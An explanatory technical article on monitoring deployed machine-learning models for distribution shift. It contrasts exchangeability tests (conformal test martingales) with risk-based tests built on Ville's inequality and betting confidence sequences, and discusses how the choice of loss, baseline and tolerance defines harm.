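# Detecting harmful distribution shift versus detecting any departure from exchangeability

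## Data streams, risk, and tests that can be checked at any time

Engineers train and validate a machine-learning model on past data, but the new cases after deployment seldom follow the same distribution for long. Populations change, hospitals buy new scanners, and the software that prepares the inputs breaks. Statisticians call any such change a distribution shift. Some shifts make the model's predictions worse, but many do not. Whoever monitors the model can therefore test whether the data have changed at all, or whether the model's error has risen by more than its user will accept. The two tests share most of their mathematics, but a shift that keeps the error acceptable should trigger only the first.

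A hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario, went through a large change in its data with little visible effect on a model's performance. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, replayed 239,235 chest X-rays from 2016 to 2020 through a classifier for 14 pathologies. When COVID-19 arrived in March 2020, a previously uncommon pattern of lung findings became frequent, and fewer patients came in with other complaints. A statistical test on the images and the classifier's outputs detected the change, with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random patient with a disease above a random patient without it, stayed roughly level. This result is less certain because software extracted the "true" diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and an average over 14 pathologies can hide worse performance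 on one of them.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) report in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* that errors rose when they ran Google's mammography system at 12 London screening sites in the winter of 2023–24. The system's output did not affect anyone's care. The team had used data from 2016 to set the score above which the system would recall a woman for further tests. After about two weeks, the system's recall rate was 11.3% in one screening service and 12.3% in the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The system would have recalled too many healthy women, so the team moved to a stricter threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Newer imaging machines may explain part of the shift, since in the team's older data one newer model had a recall rate of 10.9%, compared with 6.3% for its predecessor.

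The system ranked the women as well in London as in the earlier validation, with an AUROC of 0.98 both times, so anyone tracking only AUROC would have missed the problem. Whether a shift is harmful depends on which error the user chooses to measure.

Counting a model's errors requires true labels, which often arrive late. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of loan defaults, which show up months after the lending decision. Until the labels arrive, engineers measure changes in the inputs instead, although these measures correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

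### Streams, shifts and risk

A stream is the sequence of data points that a deployed model encounters, one at a time or in small batches. Point t has an input X_t and a true label Y_t. The source is the distribution of the data used to validate the model, and the target is the distribution of the data in deployment, which may change over time.

A stream is exchangeable if the order of its points carries no information. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) defines this formally as the condition that, for every N, the joint distribution of the first N points stays the same however they are permuted. The main case is IID data, which are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent, because an ace on the first card makes an ace on the second less likely. For infinite streams, exchangeability and IID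 are nearly equivalent, because every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID ones (de Finetti's theorem).

Researchers classify departures from exchangeability by which part of the joint distribution changes. Under covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the distribution of labels given the input, stays fixed. Under label shift, the label frequencies P(Y) change while P(X|Y) stays fixed. Under concept shift, P(Y|X) itself changes.

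Real changes often don't fit neatly into any of these cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) point out in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that an epidemic changes how common a disease is while mutations can change its symptoms, which breaks the first two assumptions together. A broken data pipeline can also mimic concept shift. Leest and colleagues describe a failed database join that records active customers of a music service as inactive. Customers behave as before, but those recorded as "inactive" now cancel less often than "inactive" customers used to. Users also can't tell from any of the three labels whether the model has become worse.

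For that one needs a loss. The loss z_t is the model's error on point t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1; for a classifier it can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The upper limit matters. If a single point could carry an unlimited loss, no finite sample would bound the true average without further assumptions about the distribution. Risk is expected loss: R_S on the source, R_T on a fixed target, and r_t for the expected loss at time t given everything that came before. When the target keeps moving there is no single R_T to estimate, and Podkopaev and Ramdas track the running risk instead, the average of the risks from the start of deployment:

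(r_1 + r_2 + … + r_t) / t.

After 900 points at risk 0.05 and 100 at risk 0.25, the running risk is 0.07. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) still uses the running risk.

Some models output a prediction set, a list of candidate labels meant to contain the true one. The natural loss is then 1 if the set leaves out the true label, which is called miscoverage, and 0 otherwise. The risk is the miscoverage rate.

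Prediction sets also rely on exchangeability for their coverage guarantee. Split conformal prediction, a standard way of building them, starts from a trained model and a held-out calibration sample. Each calibration point receives a score for how badly its true label fits the model's prediction. Suppose there are 99 calibration points and the user accepts 10% miscoverage. The method takes the 90th smallest score as a cut-off, and the prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score does not exceed it. If the calibration points and the new point are exchangeable, their scores are too, because the model was trained on separate data. MAPIE's *Exchangeability Tests*, part of the documentation of a Python library for conformal prediction, explains this step. The new point's true score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the joint ranking (ties aside), so it exceeds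 the cut-off with probability 10/100. This holds however inaccurate the model is, provided the ranking is uniform. If new points come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer holds, though actual coverage may fall, stay the same or improve.

### What goes wrong when an ordinary test is repeated

A test starts from a null hypothesis and raises an alarm when the evidence against it is strong enough. An exchangeability test has the null that the stream is exchangeable, while a risk test has the null that the risk stays within a limit the user has set. A textbook test fixes the sample size in advance and caps the probability of a false alarm, often at 5%, for that sample size only.

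Monitoring involves repeated testing, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Someone who runs a fresh 5% test on each day's data for 30 days, with nothing wrong, has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³⁰). If they instead retest all the data so far after every new point, the tests overlap heavily, so the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly, but it keeps growing. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the gap between a running average and the true mean, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed multiple. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) notes that the statistician Frank Anscombe called this practice "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted to checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data.

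In model monitoring, too, drift-detection pipelines rarely correct for repeated testing and tend to keep thresholds designed for a single test, according to Singh (2026), *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*. However, Singh's simulation is weak evidence of the damage this does. In its most striking result, a popular index raised an alarm on all 30 days even though there was no drift, but the daily batches had only 50 points. With batches of 200, the same index raised alarms on 1.6 days on average, so the small batches caused the false alarms, not the repeated testing.

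An appendix to the paper by Podkopaev and Ramdas gives a cleaner demonstration. They drew zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6 and computed lower confidence bounds for that mean with an allowed error of δ = 0.1. One bound, based on the central limit theorem, was the sample average minus 1.28 standard errors. The other used a betting construction of the kind described below. This is equivalent to monitoring a model whose risk stays at 0.6, so a lower bound above 0.6 is a false alarm.

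The central-limit bound and the betting bound both kept the false-alarm rate at the promised level when each was checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance, for 100 sizes between 20 and 1,000. A second test recomputed the bounds as the data came in, over 1,000 simulated streams of 1,000 points, and counted a stream as a false alarm if its bound had been wrong at any point so far. The false-alarm rate of the central-limit bound quickly passed 0.1, while that of the betting bound stayed below it. The failure comes from repeated checking rather than from the normal approximation. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) also makes the comparison with Hoeffding intervals, which need no approximation to guarantee coverage at any fixed sample size but are still valid for only one look.

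The obvious fix is to split the error budget δ across the looks, so that the chances of a false alarm add up to at most δ. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two ways of doing this for an endless series of looks, one after every 25 points. They gave look i a share of either δ/2^i or 6δ/(π²i²), which shrinks more slowly. Both splits control false alarms but reduce power, the ability to detect a real rise in risk.

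The halving scheme works poorly in the long run because the evidence it requires grows as fast as the data accumulate. By the tenth look, its share is already down to about 0.0001. With a true mean of 0.6, the formula puts the bound about 0.115 below the sample average at both the tenth and the fortieth looks, so a rise in risk smaller than this would very probably go undetected however long the stream ran. Under the slower split, the gap narrows to about 0.06 after 1,000 points, compared with 0.02 for a bound meant for a single look at 1,000 points.

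In the simulation, the betting bound was tighter than both corrected bounds at every sample size, and the user could check it at any time rather than only after each batch of 25. The central-limit bound, recomputed after every point using the slower split, was substantially looser than the betting bound. The corrected bounds are looser because adding up error probabilities allows for the worst case, in which false alarms at different looks never coincide. Consecutive looks use nearly the same sample, so their false alarms tend to coincide.

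### Ville's inequality

A better method uses a nonnegative supermartingale to control the whole path of the evidence at once. This is a sequence of nonnegative random quantities M_0, M_1, M_2, … in which the expected value of M_t, given everything seen up to time t − 1, is at most M_{t−1}. If the expected value is always exactly M_{t−1}, the sequence is a martingale. For example, a gambler's capital is a martingale if the games are fair and a supermartingale if they favor the casino.

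Jean Ville proved in 1939 that such a sequence, if it starts at M_0 = 1, satisfies

P(M_t ≥ 1/δ at some time t) ≤ δ

for every δ between 0 and 1. A gambler who starts with 1 in a fair game and cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20, however long the play goes on.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops when the capital first reaches 1/δ, or at time n if it hasn't by then. By the optional stopping theorem, stopping early cannot turn a fair or unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected capital at the stopping time is at most 1. Because the capital is never negative, this expectation is also at least 1/δ times the probability that the capital reaches 1/δ by time n. That probability is therefore at most δ. This holds for every n, so letting n go to infinity shows that the probability of ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ.

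Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single fixed time. Ville's inequality extends it to all times together without loosening it, which splitting the allowed error probability across times could not do.

### The wealth process and the confidence sequence

Betting against the null hypothesis turns the inequality into a test. A bettor starts with capital 1. Before each data point arrives, the bettor stakes all the current capital on a ticket. The ticket's payoff per unit staked depends on that point, is never negative, and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null is true. The capital after t points is the product of the t payoffs, and this running product W_t is the wealth process. Under the null it is a nonnegative supermartingale, because each factor has conditional mean at most 1.

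For example, the null hypothesis might be that a model's chance of error on each case is at most 10%, whatever happened before. A ticket that costs 1 and pays 1.9 when the model errs and 0.9 when it does not is fair at an error rate of exactly 10%, since 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, and loses money on average at any lower rate. If the true rate is 30%, the wealth W_t typically grows by about 13% a point and passes 10 after roughly 20 points. The test raises an alarm the first time W_t reaches 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever raising an alarm under the null is at most δ, no matter when or how often the user checks. How fast the wealth grows when the null is false depends on the choice of tickets.

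The same construction can also test exchangeability itself. Vovk and colleagues bet against exchangeability using the ranks of conformal scores. If the test raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

The second approach is to estimate the risk. An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value with probability 95% at one fixed sample size. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C_1, C_2, … that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all contain their targets. The target may change over time, so confidence sequences suit the running risk. A lower confidence sequence keeps only the lower ends, L_1, L_2, …. If the user's limit on the risk is c, the test raises an alarm at the first t with L_t > c. A false alarm can occur only if L_t exceeds the true risk at some t, which happens with probability at most δ.

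Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build confidence sequences from wealth processes. For a stream of values between 0 and 1 with a constant mean, they set up a separate betting game for every candidate mean m between 0 and 1, which is fair if m is the true mean. The confidence set at time t contains every m for which the bettor's wealth has not yet reached 1/δ. Because the game for the true mean is fair, Ville's inequality implies that the probability of ever excluding the true mean is at most δ. The lower bound passes c once the bettor's wealth has reached 1/δ in the game for every mean up to c. A confidence sequence takes more computation than a single wealth process, but it also gives the user a likely range for the risk.

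Confidence intervals that remain valid when checked at any time are wider than those computed once at a fixed sample size. One of Howard and colleagues' confidence sequences stays less than twice as wide as the fixed-sample central-limit interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. Since widths shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, matching the fixed-sample interval's precision takes at most about four times as many labelled points.

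## Why an exchangeability test alarms on harmless change

Vovk and colleagues wrote in 2021 that conformal prediction was the only known way to build a useful betting test of exchangeability. The resulting test, called a conformal test martingale, can detect many kinds of change in a data stream, but Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that it should not be the sole basis for raising an alarm about a model.

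### Score, p-value, bet, alarm

The test handles each data point in four steps. It first scores how odd the point looks. If the model predicts a number, the score can be the size of its error, |y − ŷ|. For classifiers, Podkopaev and Ramdas in effect add up the probabilities the model gave to labels it ranked above the true one, so the score is 0 when the top-ranked label is right. A score can also ignore the label, such as the distance from the input to the nearest training input. The user has to fix the scoring rule using data from outside the stream.

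The score then becomes a p-value, which is the point's rank among all points so far:

p_n = (number of points with a higher score + θ_n × number of points with the same score) / n.

The points with the same score include point n itself, and θ_n is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If three of the 99 earlier points have higher scores and the rest have lower ones, the new p-value lies between 0.03 and 0.04. Unusual points get small p-values. As long as the stream is exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed on [0, 1].

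The bettor bets that the p-values are not uniform. In the scheme Vovk and colleagues call the Simple Jumper, each bet multiplies its wealth by 1 + b(p_n − ½), where b is −1, 0 or 1. With b = −1, the bet pays 1.5 for a p-value of 0 and 0.5 for a p-value of 1, so it makes money when odd points are too common. With b = 1 it makes money when they are too rare, and b = 0 means no bet. All three pay 1 on average if the p-values are uniform, so the game is fair. The scheme splits the starting capital equally among the three bets because nobody knows in advance which way the data will shift. Before each point, it pools 1% of the money and redistributes it equally, so no bet runs out of money for long.

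The alarm goes off when total wealth reaches a threshold, such as 100 for a false-alarm probability of at most 1%. For their main demonstration, Vovk and colleagues trained models to predict the quality scores of white wines and then tested them on red wines. With a random forest, wealth reached about 10⁷⁰. The predictions also became much worse, so an alarm was right whether the goal was to detect harmful shift or any departure from exchangeability.

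MAPIE's *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier* runs the same test on simulated data, with a threshold of 20. The stream has 1,680 points, with the shift after the first 1,080. The Simple Jumper alarmed 66 points after a large shift and 192 points after a smaller one. With no shift, its wealth ended at about 0.0001, because a bettor who keeps staking money in a fair game usually loses most of it. The summary lists decisions, alarm times and wealth, but not whether the classifier made more mistakes after either shift.

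### A null hypothesis that is false from the start

Few deployed models meet a stream in which January's data could trade places with July's, or a Monday's with a Saturday's.

Seasons alone are enough to break exchangeability. For *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of datasets that drift over the years, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) considered a dataset in which a model predicts a region's precipitation class from 123 weather measurements. A model trained on October to April reached 46.1% accuracy on May to August, and one also trained on data from the later months reached 47.6%. Leaving the later months out of training therefore lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Yao and colleagues did not run an exchangeability test, but each month has more than 600,000 measurements, so a sensitive test would be very unlikely to miss the seasonal change in the data.

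They left this dataset out of the benchmark because they wanted drifts that hurt performance. We therefore can't use the benchmark to tell how often natural drift is harmless, but the harm varies a lot even among the datasets they kept. Accuracy at classifying land use from satellite images fell from 58.1% to 54.1%, while accuracy at classifying yearbook portraits by gender fell from 98.0% to 79.5%. A user who tolerates a loss of five points would want an alarm only for the portraits. The harm also didn't grow steadily with time. Models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on those from 1991–96 than on those from 1981–86.

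Patient populations also change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) trained models on intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on patients admitted up to 2019. Over that time, the share of patients recorded as white fell from 75% to 61%. Sepsis prediction worsened most, with AUROC falling by up to 0.090. Among 100 patients, 11 of them with sepsis, this meant about one more missed case.

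Guo and colleagues also used the same patients to predict death within a week and a stay of more than three days, and the drift did more damage to the length-of-stay model than to the mortality model. An exchangeability test on the patients' records would give the same result for both models because they share those records.

Changes in hospital routine can also cause detectable shifts. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* reports that shifts at one hospital came from changes in how many D-dimer and BNP blood tests its doctors ordered. At two other hospitals, upgrading to a more sensitive troponin test produced no detectable shift.

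Even a process that never changes can fail the test if its points depend on each other. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes this for forecasting models that adapt over time. Suppose that every hour, a model forecasts the next 24 hours. Two consecutive forecasts share 23 hours of outcomes, so a storm that spoils one will usually spoil the next, and the order of the errors carries information. If the model also learns from its recent errors, its updates can strengthen the dependence.

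Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, which belongs to a neighbouring field where engineers check whether an autonomous agent's surroundings still match a probabilistic model of them. A model learned from finite data is almost never exactly right, so an alarm against it is nearly certain from the start and the user learns little from it. They test a set of plausible models instead. The parallel is imperfect because exchangeability allows any distribution that stays the same. A stable enough process could therefore satisfy it exactly, although weather, hospital patients and website users are not that stable.

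The 1% guarantee covers only exchangeable streams, so it puts no limit at all on how often harmless drift will trigger the alarm.

### What determines the time of the alarm

A small calculation shows how little the alarm time has to do with harm. Suppose that the test ranks each new point against a large, fixed sample from the source, and that after a slight shift the p-values have density 1 + a(p − ½) with a = 0.2. The density runs from 0.9 at p = 0 to 1.1 at p = 1, so odd points have become slightly rarer. The best possible bet pays exactly this density, and the logarithm of the wealth then grows on average by

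∫ (1 + a(p − ½)) ln(1 + a(p − ½)) dp ≈ a²/24 ≈ 0.0017

per point. To reach a wealth of 100, the logarithm has to reach ln 100 ≈ 4.6, which takes about 2,800 points.

Now suppose the model outputs prediction sets with 10% miscoverage, built from the same scores and the same source sample. A set leaves out the true label when that label's p-value is 0.1 or less. Under this shift that happens 9.1% of the time, so the sets have become slightly more reliable. With a = −0.2, miscoverage rises to 10.9%. The growth rate depends on a², so the alarm comes after about 2,800 points in both cases. A user with a tolerance of 0.05 would not care about either change.

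A service with 100,000 cases a day collects 2,800 points in about 40 minutes, while a clinic with 20 cases a day needs 20 weeks. Halving the shift to a = 0.1 quadruples the number of points needed. The loss does not affect this number because it is not in the formula.

The figure of 2,800 assumes a bettor who knows the shift. With a fixed bet of 1 + b(p − ½), log capital grows by about ab/12 − b²/24 per point, which is positive only if b lies between 0 and 2a. The Simple Jumper bets with b = 1 and b = −1, which are far too large in magnitude for a shift this small, so it may well miss the shift. Missing small shifts spares the user some alarms about harmless changes, but the size of a shift in the scores is a poor guide to its harm.

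Kore and colleagues added extra male patients to the later sample of their X-ray data. With 500 images on each side, their test never came close to significance, but with 4,000 it detected the change once the extra men made up 40% of the later sample. Sensitivity also depended on who the extra patients were. The test detected a change with 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35, compared with 30% for those over 65. The classifier's AUROC stayed fairly stable under most of these changes.

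Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, constructed changes that could not do harm. Their chest X-ray classifiers condense each image into 1,024 numbers, from which the last layer computes 18 outputs. Moving along many directions in this 1,024-dimensional space does not change the outputs. The team shifted the numbers along such a direction, at three strengths in each of two classifiers. The outputs stayed the same to within rounding error, but a test on a compressed version of the 1,024 numbers alarmed all six times, while a test on five of the outputs never alarmed.

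For 30 more ordinary changes to the images, such as blur, noise and rotation, the test on the internal numbers alarmed 97% of the time and the test on the outputs 52%. Badea and colleagues compared fixed batches instead of using martingales, and both classifiers did not meet the study's own quality standard. Neither limitation affects the six constructed cases, which rest on linear algebra. Two better classifiers gave the same result, and in both, the test on the internal numbers also missed all six changes that the team had designed to move the outputs.

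The calculation changes if new data join the reference sample, as in the p-value formula above, because shifted points are then increasingly ranked against other shifted points. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) calls this test-time contamination. If n₀ points came before the shift and m after it, the departure from uniformity shrinks from a to about a·n₀/(n₀ + m). Summed over all later points, log wealth grows by only about a²n₀/24, however long the stream runs. With a = 0.2, even the best bettor needs about 2,800 points before the shift to expect to reach a wealth of 100. A bettor who keeps b = a starts to lose money, on average, once the shifted points outnumber the earlier ones.

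Vovk and colleagues observed this decay in the wine data. With the score |y − ŷ|, one of their three wealth paths stopped growing after 1,100 white wines followed by about 900 red ones. By then the red wines no longer looked unusual relative to the earlier data, although the model predicted them no more accurately than before.

### How the two null hypotheses are related

If the source and deployment data together form one exchangeable sequence, every point has the same distribution. A model trained on separate data then has the same expected loss on every point, so its risk has not risen. A harmful shift therefore always violates exchangeability, but exchangeability can also fail without any rise in risk. For this reason, an alarm from a valid risk test is also valid evidence against exchangeability, while an alarm from an exchangeability test is not evidence that risk has passed the tolerance.

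All this assumes that the test uses source data. A test that uses only the deployment stream can miss a harmful shift. If the distribution shifted before the first point and did not change again, the stream is exchangeable, so the test has no departure to detect.

Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate these points with label shift between two classes in the plane. In one version, the class centres lie at −2 and 2 on the horizontal axis, with standard normal noise, and the share of class 1 falls from 70% on the source to 30% on the target. The best classifier for the source misclassifies about 2.1% of source points and 3.0% of target points. The error rate rises by less than one percentage point despite the large change in class shares, because the classes barely overlap.

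In their main version the centres lie at −1 and 1, so the classes overlap much more, and the source share of class 1 is 0.25. The best source classifier predicts class 1 when the horizontal coordinate x satisfies 2x > ln(0.75/0.25), which means x > 0.549. It then makes errors on

- class 1 with probability Φ(0.549 − 1) ≈ 0.326,
- class 0 with probability 1 − Φ(0.549 + 1) ≈ 0.061,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If class 1 has share π on the target, the risk is

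R_T = 0.061(1 − π) + 0.326π ≈ 0.061 + 0.265π.

The risk on the source is 0.127, so a tolerance of 0.05 puts the limit at 0.177. The risk exceeds that limit once π rises above about 0.44. Below that share the shift is benign, and below 0.25 the classifier does better than on the source.

Podkopaev and Ramdas then ran conformal test martingales on five such streams, 50 times each. They used the classifier score described above and a mixture of bets on small p-values.

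| Stream | Share of class 1 | Risk (limit 0.177) | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful from the first point | 0.75 throughout | 0.260 | Did not grow |
| Harmful after 100 source points | 0.25, then 0.75 | 0.127, then 0.260 | Few runs reached the threshold |
| Slow, benign drift | 0.10 to 0.45, up 0.05 every 75 points | 0.087 to 0.180 | Weak detection |
| Slow, harmful drift | 0.50 to 0.85, up 0.05 every 75 points | 0.193 to 0.286 | Much like the benign drift |
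| Steep, harmful drift | 0.10 to 0.90, up 0.20 every 150 points | 0.087 to 0.300 | Consistent detection |

The two slow drifts are the most telling. The error rate rises by about 0.093 from start to finish in both, and the test ranks the points of a stream only against each other. It has no access to the source risk of 0.127, so it can't tell that one stream starts below that level and the other well above it. (The last step of the benign drift, at a share of 0.45, is in fact just over the limit. It lasts for only 75 points, and the running risk never exceeds 0.134.)

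However, the set-up puts the martingales at a disadvantage, because they had at most 100 source points, whereas Vovk and colleagues start theirs on about 1,100 calibration points. With a long source sample, the harmful drift would look abnormal from its first batch, while the benign drift would start with fewer errors than the source and end with somewhat more. The two wealth paths would then probably no longer look alike.

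A larger source sample would not stop the test from raising alarms about acceptable changes. If the share of class 1 settles at 0.35, the risk rises by 0.027, about half the increase the user accepts. When new observations are ranked against a large, fixed source sample, their p-values are no longer uniform, and the wealth of a bettor who adapts to them grows without limit. Betting only on small p-values would prevent most alarms about improvements, such as a fall in the share to 0.10, but not alarms about tolerable increases in risk. No wealth threshold corresponds to a 0.05 rise in risk, because wealth measures the strength of the evidence of change, which keeps increasing with more data even if the change is small.

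### The case for exchangeability tests

Vovk and colleagues designed their test to tell engineers when to retrain a model, and they partly anticipated the objection that it alarms on harmless change. If the score depends on the prediction error and the model still predicts well after a covariate shift, the scores hardly change and the test doesn't raise an alarm. They consider this desirable, since the model doesn't need retraining. In the wine data, with scores that used the signed error y − ŷ, wealth grew fastest for the multilayer perceptron, a type of neural network and the model whose accuracy had fallen most.

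So the choice of score can make the test track harm more closely. But one dataset with one abrupt shift is weak evidence for a general link, and the score |y − ŷ|, which matches the loss more closely than the signed error does, gave slower growth. The simulations of Podkopaev and Ramdas also used a score that reflects performance, and it did not distinguish between the two slow drifts.

Vovk and colleagues also advise adding new data in randomly shuffled batches, so that the test does not react to irrelevant patterns in the order. Shuffling each week's data would hide differences between mornings and evenings or between weekdays and weekends, but not seasonal changes or a gradual change in users. The test also has to wait for each batch to fill.

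The strongest argument for testing exchangeability is that the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction depends on it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) recommends martingales for checking whether a calibrated model still operates under the conditions that made it valid. Someone who has promised 90% coverage based on the theorem needs to know when the theorem stops applying, even if actual coverage is still fine, so the objection about harmless alarms does not apply to this use.

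The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than an alarm. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change in the data that leaves the p-values uniform, even though the score uses full knowledge of the distribution before the change. Conformal test martingales detect change by betting that the p-values are not uniform, so any martingale that uses this score will miss it. Prediction sets that use the same score and reference sample would keep their coverage, since a set misses the true label only when that label's p-value is small. Other losses could still rise without triggering an alarm.

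An exchangeability test also spares the user the awkward choice of a tolerance, but in effect it sets the tolerance to zero for every change that the score can register. The objection is to this zero tolerance, so avoiding the choice is an advantage only for users who want an alarm for every such change.

Exchangeability tests also have the advantage that they can run on inputs alone. When labels arrive months late, a direct test of the loss has to wait for them, but the distance from each input to its nearest training example is available at once. A test on inputs can also expose a flaw in how users measure risk. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that checks a triage model every month on 90 men and 10 women, to match its patients. Suppose the model is 90% accurate for men and 80% accurate for women. If the patient mix flips to 90% women, the true error rate rises from 11% to 19%, but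 the monthly check still shows 11%. A test on the inputs could reveal that the sample no longer matches the patients.

But such a test can't detect concept shift if the input distribution stays the same, so the model may fail badly without an alarm.

Lastly, a change in the inputs may come before the harm. In the wine data, the score that ignored labels raised the alarm sooner than any score that used them. But the switch from white to red was abrupt and harmful from the start, so the result shows that the test was fast, not that it can predict harm. Judging it as an early warning would require knowing what share of its alarms precede a rise in risk, and the hospital data above contain both harmful and harmless drift. Kore and colleagues suggest letting a drift alarm trigger the expensive work of labelling new cases and measuring performance again, which is useful whatever that share is.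 A harmless alarm would then lead to extra labelling rather than an unnecessary retraining.

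## Defining harm: the loss, the baseline and the tolerance

A user who wants alarms only for harmful shifts has to define harm precisely enough to test for it, by choosing a loss, a baseline to compare it with, and the period over which to compare them. Two users with the same model and the same stream can correctly reach opposite verdicts if they make different choices.

### The loss

The simplest loss, misclassification, counts all mistakes equally, but users seldom consider them equally bad. Suppose that missing a disease is ten times as bad as a false positive. Per 1,000 patients, a classifier makes 10 misses and 90 false positives on the source distribution, then 40 misses and 40 false positives after a shift. The classifier's misclassification rate falls from 0.10 to 0.08. But under a weighted loss that counts a miss as 1 and a false positive as 0.1, its risk more than doubles, from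 0.019 to 0.044.

The weights also change the scale of the loss. A tolerance of 0.05 may be sensible for a misclassification rate of 0.10, but it would let the weighted risk rise to 0.069, more than three times its source value. Users therefore need to choose the loss first and then set the tolerance on its scale.

For models that output probabilities, a common choice is the Brier score. With two classes, it is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). A correct prediction made with 60% confidence scores 0.16 and one made with 90% confidence scores 0.01, while misclassification gives both a loss of 0. Podkopaev and Ramdas split the expected score into three parts:

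Brier risk = calibration error − sharpness + label uncertainty.

Calibration error is the mismatch between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Sharpness is how much those frequencies vary from one prediction to another. Label uncertainty is π(1 − π), where π is the share of class 1, and does not depend on the model. Suppose a model correctly gives low-risk patients a 5% chance of disease and ambiguous patients a 50% chance. If the stream changes from only low-risk patients to only ambiguous ones, the Brier risk rises from 0.0475 to 0.25, although every predicted probability is still correct. The model now helps doctors less, but retraining it on the same inputs would not improve it. Whether this shift is harmful depends on what the user plans to do about it.

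With more than two classes, the score has several versions. One uses only the probability of the label the model ranks first. In a simulation with four overlapping classes, Podkopaev and Ramdas found that this version did not rise significantly under label shift in the region where the classes overlap most, but the version that uses all the probabilities did.

Miscoverage has a different weakness, since a model can keep it low by producing larger prediction sets. A set that contains every label never misses, but it is useless. In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) monitor sets that contain every label whose predicted probability exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose there are ten classes and the threshold is 0.08. If the model becomes so unsure on new data that it gives every label a probability of 0.1, every set contains all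 ten labels and miscoverage falls to zero.

Some methods deliberately enlarge the prediction sets. Rolling risk control, which Timans and colleagues compare with their own approach, adjusts set size after each miss or success to keep average miscoverage near a target. Miscoverage can therefore stay steady while the sets grow. Monitoring a second loss, set size divided by the number of possible labels, would reveal this growth without requiring true labels.

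All these losses have a maximum. The logarithmic loss, which engineers often use to train classifiers, has none, because it is infinite when the model gives the true label a probability of zero. Without a maximum, rare cases can account for most of the risk and still be missing from a sample. Suppose one case in 10,000 has a loss of 10,000 and all others have none. The risk is 1, but a sample of 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of containing no bad case and therefore having an average loss of 0. Capping the loss makes a test possible, but it treats every error above the cap as equally bad. For numerical predictions, Podkopaev and Ramdas consider a cap reasonable when the model predicts rain or snow but possibly not when it predicts financial losses.

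### The baseline

The main null hypothesis of Podkopaev and Ramdas allows a fixed rise over the source risk, R_T ≤ R_S + ε. They also test for a relative rise, with the null R_T ≤ (1 + ρ)R_S, and describe a variant with a fixed limit, R_T ≤ c. The three baselines treat good and poor models very differently:

| Source risk | Highest acceptable risk with ε = 0.05 | With ρ = 0.5 | With c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
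| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.15, already exceeded |

The absolute tolerance allows the good model's error to more than triple. The relative tolerance allows the good model only a small increase, but it allows the poor model's error to approach that of random guessing if there are two equally common classes. Under the fixed limit, the good model's error could rise sevenfold without an alarm, while the poor model would exceed the limit even if nothing had changed. An alarm against a fixed limit is therefore evidence of a shift only if the source risk was below that limit.

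A fixed limit suits users who have promised a certain level of performance, such as at most 10% miscoverage, and it doesn't require them to estimate the source risk. A baseline tied to the source depends on the quality of the validation data. If those data were unusually easy, the model's risk may exceed the tolerance from its first day in use.

Another baseline is the performance of a newer model. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (2023) describes a procedure that tests for shift only where the current period's model performs significantly better than the previous period's. This comparison comes closer to measuring how much retraining would help. It would not flag the ambiguous patients above, because no newer model could predict their outcomes better from the same inputs.

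### The stretch of time

Let b be the highest acceptable risk under whichever baseline the user has chosen. There are three common null hypotheses:

- **Constant target risk:** R_T ≤ b, where the target data are IID.
- **Running risk:** (r_1 + … + r_t)/t ≤ b for every t.
- **Risk at every step:** r_t ≤ b for every t.

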